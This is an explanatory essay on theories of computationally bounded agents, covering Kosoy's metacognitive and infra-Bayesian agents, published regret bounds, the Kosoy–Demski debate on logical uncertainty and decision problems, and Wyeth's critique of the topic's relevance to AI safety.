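Kosoy's main example shows why an agent benefits from thinking before it faces a decision. A short program P1 describes how the world behaves but runs slowly. A much longer program P2 computes the same function quickly. The agent has to act before P1 would finish, so only P2 is useful when it has to decide.

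To illustrate the trade-off, suppose P1 is 30 bits long and takes an hour to run, while P2 is 600 bits long and takes a millisecond. Every day the agent has one second to predict a yes-or-no event, then sees the outcome. If each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and each observation rules out about half the remaining candidates, the agent needs about as many observations to identify a program as the program has bits.

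| What the agent learns | How it learns | Amount needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: the world follows P1 | Observing the world | 30 observations | 30 days |
| H2: the world follows P2 | Observing the world | 600 observations | 600 days |
| M: P1 and P2 give the same outputs | Running both programs | 600 comparisons | 600 hours, or 25 days |

An agent that learns only from the world takes 600 days to trust P2. A metacognitive agent can learn H1 from the world and use its spare time to learn M. Testing P1 against the 30 observations takes another 30 hours, so the agent needs 630 hours of computing, which fits into 30 days. After that, it can use P2, because H1 and M together imply H2, and so it reaches the same performance 570 days earlier.

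The agent has seen the two programs agree on 600 inputs. This is good evidence that they agree on most inputs of the same kind, but it does not prove M, and the programs may still differ on rare inputs.

The count also leaves out the work of finding the programs. There are about a billion programs of 30 bits and about 10^180 of 600 bits, so the agent cannot try them one by one. The example shows that the agent needs much less data from the world, but it doesn't show that the agent can do all the necessary computing.

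Kosoy proposes turning the example into a general requirement. If a mathematical hypothesis M and a physical hypothesis H are both true, the agent should learn to use them together once it has enough mathematical samples given the complexity of M and enough physical samples given the complexity of H. Nobody has yet shown that a feasible algorithm can meet this requirement for a rich class of programs.

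### Learning a machine by asking questions

Some simpler classes of programs, such as finite automata, can be searched efficiently. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads a string of symbols and gives an answer. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to build on algorithms that identify an unknown automaton with two kinds of query. The learner can run the unknown automaton on any input. It can also propose an automaton and, if the proposal is wrong, receive a counterexample, which is an input on which the two automata give different answers. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of states in the smallest correct automaton.

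Suppose the unknown automaton answers yes if the number of 1s in the input is a multiple of 3. The learner tries the empty string and "0" and gets yes both times, then tries "1", "10" and "11" and gets no each time. It proposes a machine with two states that answers no once it has seen a 1. The counterexample is "111", for which the correct answer is yes.

The learner can now tell that "1" and "11" must leave the automaton in different states, because adding a 1 to each gives "11", with the answer no, and "111", with the answer yes. The learner therefore adds a third state. It uses a few more runs to work out how the states are connected, and its next proposal is correct.

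Counterexamples can save an enormous amount of work. An automaton that accepts only one 40-bit password has about 40 states, but finding the password by running the automaton could take a trillion attempts. If the agent instead proposes that the automaton rejects every input, the only possible counterexample is the password itself.

A computer will run any program the agent submits, but it does not supply counterexamples. Kosoy describes two substitutes. If the agent knows which inputs are likely to matter, it can test its proposal on a random sample of them. A proposal that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 such tests. The agent would probably miss the 40-bit password this way, but an input that rare would hardly affect its average performance. If the agent instead must predict outputs one after another, every mistake it makes is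 a counterexample, so the total number of mistakes is limited.

These guarantees are proved only for finite automata, which cannot do many useful computations. For example, no finite automaton can correctly test numbers of every length for primality. Kosoy leaves open whether an agent could use similar queries to plan in a world that it describes with programs. It would need a counterexample whenever a plan did worse than the agent had expected from its beliefs about computations.

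### Learning first and acting afterwards

A later proposal by Kosoy separates thinking from acting and divides the agent into three parts. The simulator is a computer that runs whatever programs it is given. The learner chooses what to run and studies the results. The controller is another computer, connected to the outside world. During training, the learner experiments with the simulator and receives no observations from the world. When training ends, it writes a program for the controller, which then takes all of the agent's actions. In the earlier example, the learner would compare P1 with P2 during training and then install P2.

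The proposal is part of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel in which an agent has a single set of beliefs about computations and the physical world. Each hypothesis covers both what programs would output and which programs the universe runs. The agent's own program is one of these programs, so the agent can reason about itself as part of the world.

Kosoy requires the agent's regret to approach zero as the training time grows. This regret depends on the consequences of the agent's decisions, judged by the beliefs about the physical universe that it has before training. The agent does not have to learn anything about computations that never finish, so unprovable conjectures like those that cause problems for the probabilistic theories do not prevent it from meeting the requirement.

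As a simplification, the requirement ignores the side effects of running programs on the simulator, because an agent that had to worry about them could not experiment freely. It also assumes that the learner can choose its tests at random. If the learner always compared P1 and P2 on the inputs 1 to 600, then under a worst-case hypothesis the programs could agree on exactly those inputs and differ on all the others. Kosoy presents the requirement as a definition of what a good agent would achieve, not as an algorithm with a proof.

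### What the published bounds cover

The regret bounds published since 2024 concern the infra-Bayesian part of the programme. In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy studies slot-machine problems in which each action has a set of possible distributions. One example is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The average number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined is constant, but the split between them is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. Suppose there are 1,000 such trips. If beach drivers wait 10 seconds and cinema drivers 50, the total wait could be as much as 50,000 seconds. If everyone waits 30 seconds, it is always 30,000. The city can learn the combined number of trips without being able to learn the split, and it needs that number to weigh these drivers against the traffic on a crossing road.

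Kosoy proves that the regret in problems of this type grows roughly as √N, even with infinitely many possible settings for the lights. The bound is also proportional to Z², where Z is the number of unknown parameters. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduces this factor to Z, which makes the bound 50 times smaller for a problem with 50 parameters.

The method works for a much wider range of problems. It estimates what each action will lead to, then picks actions that either get about as much reward as the plausible hypotheses guarantee or help to tell those hypotheses apart. The estimates come from a betting market, partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from what it allows. A pessimistic bettor makes money if the market overestimates rewards.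 The algorithm sets the market's predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor that kept winning would eventually have more than all the money, which is impossible, so the predictions cannot keep straying far from what a true hypothesis allows or keep overestimating rewards.

Unlike the theorems about logical inductors, this argument gives explicit rates. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 99 percent probability that the market's total error relative to a true hypothesis is at most ln(2 × 1,000/0.01) ≈ 12.2, however many rounds there are. The error in each round is the square of a standard distance between distributions and lies between 0 and 1. With the same probability, the market overestimates rewards by at most about 4,700 in total over a million rounds, or an average of 0.0047 per round. In exchange, the market has a much narrower task than a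 logical inductor, since it only predicts the results of actions under a finite list of hypotheses.

Appel and Kosoy also cover tasks with several steps that start afresh in each episode. If an episode has H steps, S possible states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is of order

√(H² × S³ × A × T),

apart from logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret falls by a factor of 10, and the old one by a factor of less than 5. The proof uses hypotheses that recommend one action in each situation and guarantee a minimum for the reward plus a score for the next state. They resemble the hypotheses of a BRIA, but the score for the next state lets them support plans of several steps.

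*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) proves a side result about prediction without actions. The learner may name several possible answers, and its hypotheses may allow several too. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds stays bounded, grows as √N, or grows as N, up to logarithmic factors.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind and compared it with ordinary Bayesian agents. In one experiment, two slot machines pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, but in a "risky" world the better machine sometimes costs the player 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that started out 99 percent sure its world was safe had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right initial probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian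 one. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right initial probability. The experiment does not test irreversible mistakes, because the agent can keep playing after a loss, although Aryal and colleagues call the risky machine a trap. The agent also handles only problems in which the state never changes, and its regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

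None of these agents chooses programs to run. One could try to fit a metacognitive agent into the episodic setting by counting each program run as a step and each output as part of the state. Suppose the agent runs 20 programs with one-bit outputs and then makes a decision, with two options at every step. It needs about 2^20 states to remember the outputs, and H is 21. If the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the bound of Appel and Kosoy is uninformative until T exceeds

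21² × (2^20)³ × 2 ≈ 10^21 episodes.

Part of the problem is that the bound treats every combination of outputs as a separate state, so it makes no use of relations between programs, such as the agreement between P1 and P2. Each episode also starts afresh, which rules out traps that last beyond one episode. Appel and Kosoy do not limit how long their own algorithm runs, although a metacognitive agent is meant to save computing time.

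## Does a bounded agent need beliefs about mathematics, or is good performance enough?

Kosoy first described the metacognitive agent in 2019, during an online exchange with Demski. Demski held that a theory of bounded agents has to explain how they reason about mathematics, while Kosoy thought it should describe how well they perform. She proposed the agent with a computer partly to capture the part of his argument she agreed with.

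### Prediction as practice for action

Demski asks what an agent that learns from reward alone would gain if its designer also tested its predictions. Such an agent tries out strategies and keeps the ones that earn the most, without requiring them to predict anything. The gain is hard to identify because a strategy that needs predictions can already make its own. Prediction still seems to help, and Demski's explanation is that it provides far more feedback. For example, someone who watches traffic for a week can learn a lot about driving without touching a car. Predicting and earning reward are different tasks, but a way of thinking that does well at predicting is more likely to do well at earning reward.

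Demski's next premise is that reasoning about logic helps in the same way. An agent can set itself mathematical puzzles, check the answers, and keep the methods that worked. He would not limit the puzzles to calculations that are sure to finish, because any such limit might exclude useful puzzles that are solvable but not obviously solvable.

He concludes that an agent that reasons well can often do well in situations it has not met before. He suspects that an agent that quickly becomes good at chess has been learning from imagined games. He admits that he could not turn this into a precise conjecture, and that the benefit might be only better starting weights on the strategies.

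Kosoy rejected the starting point, arguing that researchers can only speculate about how intelligent agents work inside but should be able to say what makes an agent intelligent. Her usual standard, a regret bound, refers only to reward. Prediction still has a place in the theory because it helps to prove the bound. Many of her proofs use an agent that picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, and then revises its beliefs.

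She wanted logic to be justified in the same way. She could describe simple models in which better predictions lead to more reward, but she knew of no such model for logic and said she would be glad to be proved wrong. She also doubted that an agent needs logic to reason about calculations it cannot complete. An agent can only run a program for a limited time, and she expected that any workable method of reasoning about the rest of the computation would do just as well without formal proofs.

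A performance standard can also require an agent to have a certain internal structure. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with low average regret under uncertainty must have a model of the world and a memory that works like beliefs. This favours Kosoy's order of work, in which beliefs follow from good performance. But these are beliefs about the environment, so the result doesn't settle whether good performance also requires beliefs about mathematics.

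### Learning chess from the rules

Suppose someone explains the rules of chess to an agent that has never seen a game. The rules determine the best moves in every position, so the agent lacks only the time to work them out. If it learns by playing opponents at one hour per game, 10,000 games take more than a year, but it can play that many against itself in less than three hours at one game per second.

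Kosoy pointed out that the agent must have had some experience, or it could not have understood the rules. Demski agreed, but said this experience might be enough to learn the rules and still far too little to play well, and that from then on the agent is short of thinking time rather than games. He also wanted the agent to see for itself that practice games would help, so that the designer would not have to arrange them.

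Kosoy's example of a short, slow program and a long, fast one fits this case. A program that searches every line of play is short but far too slow to use, while one that plays well at normal speed is much longer. An agent with a computer can look for the faster program in its spare time.

Chess therefore supports Demski's claim that agents gain from reasoning in advance. It gives less support to the claim that they need probabilities for mathematical statements. An agent that plays against itself has to treat the results of imagined games as evidence about real ones. This is a belief about computations, but a narrow one, because the agent learns only from games it has finished and may never consider a general statement such as "White can always force at least a draw".

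Demski answered that he had never meant the agent to get its feedback from proofs. It would test its ways of reasoning on programs it can run, then apply the successful ones to programs it can't. Kosoy thought this idea had merit and that a metacognitive agent could carry it out, still without formal logic.

### A decision that comes only once

A single choice between the 10^100-th binary digit of pi and a sure 0.6 is harder for a theory based on performance. If the agent takes the 0.6, it misses 0.4 when the digit is 1. If it takes the digit, it misses 0.6 when the digit is 0. By taking the digit with a probability of 0.4, it can limit its expected loss to 0.24 in both cases:

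0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if the digit is 1, and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if the digit is 0.

But arithmetic rules out one of these cases. A designer who protects the agent against both is already treating a mathematical falsehood as possible, and one who averages over them needs weights. For a one-time decision, a performance standard still involves uncertainty about mathematics, in the list of cases the agent has to be ready for.

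Demski replies that the agent has had practice. It can calculate a million early digits, see that about half are ones, and look for a pattern without finding any. He and others describe this with an informal notion of "logical time", in which a calculation comes later than the calculations it depends on. If a chess player imagines a game in which a move leads to defeat, and so rejects the move, the player is logically later than the imagined game. In this sense every game is a repeated game, because a player can first study smaller versions of it, including versions in which both players have less time to think.

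The agent still has to judge which smaller versions of a problem resemble the real one. For example, nobody has proved that the early digits of pi are representative of the later ones.

Kosoy objected to the suggestion that an agent with logic could succeed on its first try where a learning agent could not. If learning theory proves that something is impossible, it is impossible for every agent, including one that proves theorems. For example, reasoning does not help an agent choose between two doors if nothing it can calculate reveals which is the good one. She wanted a requirement that specifies when success on the first try is possible. Her proposal to count mathematical and physical samples separately partly achieves this. An agent could then meet the requirement after very few observations of the world, if it had run enough experiments on its computer.

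### Newcomb's problem, once and many times

Kosoy complained more broadly that decision theorists give the agent a complete description of its situation and ask only what it should do. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, the open box contains $1,000 and the closed box contains $1 million or nothing. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in place, so taking the open box always adds $1,000.

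Kosoy asks how the agent came to know about the predictor. A real agent has to learn such things, which normally takes many rounds. She wrote that any reinforcement learner in the repeated game will end up taking one box, because that choice brings the money. It comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there.

This holds if the predictor foresees every choice, including the agent's random experiments, but it doesn't hold in general. If the predictor knows only what the agent usually does, the agent finds that taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more and learns to do so, as a BRIA does in the same situation. This is an instance of Bell and colleagues' theorem that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies.

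Aryal and colleagues see that theorem as a reason to evaluate whole policies, and their infra-Bayesian agent finds the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. But the agent is given a model of the type of environment it faces, so the experiment does not show how it could have learned that there was a predictor.

Repetition also clarifies a problem known as XOR blackmail. Termites would cause $1 million of damage to the agent's house. A reliable predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the house has termites or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An agent that pays therefore gets the letter only when its house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Suppose the situation recurs and the house has termites 1 percent of the time. Termites cost every agent an average of $10,000 per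 round. An agent that pays also gets the letter in the other 99 percent of rounds, so it loses an average of $990 more per round than an agent that refuses.

Kosoy noted that ordinary reinforcement learning guarantees little here because the environment contains a predictor more complex than the agent. She believed that hypotheses describing only part of the environment would solve both this problem and the repeated Newcomb problem.

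She conceded that they do not solve Garrabrant's coin problem, where the reward on seeing a 1 depends on what the agent would have done on seeing a 0. It is unclear how any agent could learn of such a dependence from experience. Her remedy is to let the agent commit to a policy before each toss, so that it can observe what different policies earn. This turns the problem into an ordinary one, but it does not help an agent that first hears of the offer after the toss.

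### Who chooses the sequence of problems?

Demski accepted much of this. A learning agent may fail at any particular problem because it started with poor beliefs, so a theorist can only require it to do well eventually, over a sequence of similar problems. But someone has to say which problems are similar. He endorsed a condition, which he credits to Jack Gallagher, that the theorist may judge an agent over a sequence but the agent must not be told what the sequence is.

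Averaging decision theory, one of Demski's own proposals, fails this condition. It picks the strategy with the best average result over a sequence of training problems. Suppose a predictor looks at a remote digit of pi. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had it been odd. The agent learns that the digit is odd and has to decide whether to pay.

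If the training sequence uses a different digit each time and half of them are even, a policy of paying earns an average of

1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950.

If the sequence repeats this one digit, the same policy loses $100 every time. Under the theory, the agent should pay in the first case and refuse in the second, although it faces the same decision in both. The choice of training problems in effect determines the answer, which is why Gallagher regarded the theory as cheating.

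Kosoy's position has the same difficulty. A regret bound covers a sequence of rounds, so a theorist who wants to apply it to a single decision has to choose a sequence that contains that decision. Kosoy accepted this. She argued that without a training sequence, asking what the agent should do may be a poor place to start, or may be meaningless. Demski wanted the agent to search through logic for comparable cases itself. The agent would then not depend on the designer's choice, but he had no account of how it should decide which cases are comparable.

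### Where the two positions came closer

The only class of problems Kosoy was unsure about was cooperation between agents that reason about each other. Demski thought that if two agents know each other's source code, a single game between them resembles a repeated game. Kosoy would study this using a population of learning agents that meet in pairs, play once, and see each other's code. She then described a game that comes close to his idea.

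Each player submits a program, which receives the other program as input and must always have a provisional move ready. At every step, the run ends with a small probability ε, and the provisional moves at that moment count. One possible program starts with "cooperate", simulates the other program, and copies its current provisional move. Because both programs always have a provisional move, neither has to wait for a simulation that never finishes.

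Take the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 0.75, mutual defection gives 0.25, and a lone defector gets 1. Suppose that the copying program lags one step behind. A program that cooperates throughout gets 0.75 against it. A program that defects from the start gets 1 if the run ends at the first step and 0.25 otherwise, for an average of

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0.25.

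If ε is 0.01, this is about 0.26. Defecting is better only if ε is above 2/3, so two copying programs are in equilibrium for smaller values. The players meet only once, but the steps of the calculation take the place of repeated rounds. This is Demski's logical time in a form we can analyze with a theory of rewards.

Kosoy said that logical induction had influenced her to give up complete hypotheses in favour of partial ones, though she did not think that logic was the important part of it. Demski agreed that an agent with a computer would capture some of what he wanted, but he still wanted an account of things that people seem to do easily, such as making a rough guess at whether a statement of arithmetic is true. Logical induction is far too slow to be how people do this, but he valued it because it defines what doing it well would mean.

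In a later discussion, Demski suggested that agents could unlearn logical mistakes the same way they unlearn empirical ones. Suppose an agent knows that the short sides of a right-angled triangle measure 20 and 21, but has not worked out that the third side measures 29. A bookie who has done the calculation can win money from the agent. One could call this a Dutch book, because the agent's information settles the answer, or a case of inside knowledge, like that of someone who has seen a racehorse go lame. Demski proposed dropping the distinction. The agent should learn to stop betting with either person after losing often enough, and the theory should guarantee only that the agent's total losses are limited.

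His correspondent saw this as a reason to keep ordinary probability, since an agent can assign probabilities to the possible lengths and avoid anyone who keeps winning. Demski did not object to using numbers for degrees of belief, but he objected to requiring that they obey the axioms exactly, which takes more computing power than a real agent has. The suggested limit on total losses brings him closer to Kosoy, because it concerns performance.

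### Are neural networks a different case?

The participants in this exchange assumed that a theory of computational uncertainty would be useful for AI safety. Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the study of joint AIXI, questioned this in *Considering the Relevance of Computational Uncertainty for AI Safety* (November 2025). Wyeth argues that the original case for the theory rested on a kind of AI that nobody is building.

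That AI would have been a program in ordinary code that worked for well-understood reasons and improved itself by rewriting that code. To do so safely, it would have to trust a successor whose calculations it could not predict, so its designers would need a theory of such trust. Today's systems consist of trillions of numbers that nobody can interpret. An AI engineer of this type would probably train a new system instead of rewriting itself, and would face the same problem human developers face now. Wyeth adds that if people can align the first AI engineer that surpasses them, it should be able to align the next by similar means. He does not suggest leaving the whole problem to AI, because his argument depends on people aligning that first engineer.

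Wyeth also argues that uncertainty about a neural network is like ordinary scientific uncertainty. He imagines a neuroscientist who records someone's brain activity in full detail and tries to predict their next word. Her best model is too slow to keep up, so she uses a simpler one that takes only a few summary features of the data. He thinks she is in much the same position as a colleague whose sensors record only those features. Developers can run a network on any particular input, but they don't know which inputs it will receive.

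The comparison works for practical purposes, but it doesn't remove the conflict with the axioms of probability. Good's statistician could treat 2/π as unknown only if the assistant hid the shape of the region. Similarly, the neuroscientist has to ignore data she already has. Unlike her colleague, she can also learn more from the data by thinking for longer.

That option matters most for events too rare to appear in tests. Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimated the probabilities of such events from a network's weights, with a computing budget too small for sampling to be useful. However, their networks had random weights, and Wyeth would count such work as ordinary applied mathematics that needs no new philosophy. The history is mixed on this point, since the project began with an attempt to define good reasoning about unproved quantities, but the algorithm that worked is judged simply by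 its average squared error.

### What the theory might still be for

Wyeth grants several reasons to continue. If an AI is supposed to do what its user would want after thinking for longer, someone has to work out what the user would conclude, which is a question about an unfinished computation. It would also help to know which computations people can safely delegate. He doubts that either is the main obstacle, since he thinks directing an AI at any chosen goal is harder than working out what the goal should be.

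Demski (2024) had already given a broader reason in *Seeking Collaborators*, which presents the study of self-modification as one part of a theory of trust. A property "tiles" if an agent will not choose to modify it away when both the agent and its successor have it. Theorems like those about tiling might also establish when a person can trust an AI, or when an AI would leave human decisions alone. In each case, one party has to rely on another whose actions it cannot calculate in advance. This is true however the successor was made, so Wyeth's point about training does not answer Demski's argument. Demski also remarks that "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name than "logical uncertainty".

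Demski has given up the older approach of requiring an agent to prove that its successor is safe, which met an obstacle in Löb's theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, instead sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), that work treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known and certain effects, while a later paper gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. On *Abram Demski*, his research group's page at the AI safety training programme MATS, he calls an agent's trust in itself the simpler case, and already a difficult one. He concedes in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers might solve the problem for AI systems with fully specified values and still learn little about when people should trust AI.

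Wyeth also objects that the general problem is intractable, about as hard as the main open questions of complexity theory. Earlier results lend this some support. Kosoy's proof that 1/2 is the best estimate of a hard-core bit assumes that one-way functions exist, and Neyman's theorem limits what any efficient heuristic estimator can do unless P = PP. These results do not rule out solving special cases, and Wyeth advises identifying the ones that safety requires.

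In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026) says he does not expect a clean theory of bounded agents. He compares agency to biological life, which has common principles but many different mechanisms. One critic replied that the flaws in expected utility theory suggest a better theory exists. Another argued that a good theory of agents with limited computing power should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limit rises. Wyeth answered that such a theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition is not evidence that the theory exists. Logical inductors meet a version of it, since their prices become coherent in the limit, but so do reasoners whose beliefs are useless at every time that matters.

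He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who he thinks are working directly on the general question and should continue. He recommends that most others work on narrower questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably accept correction from another.
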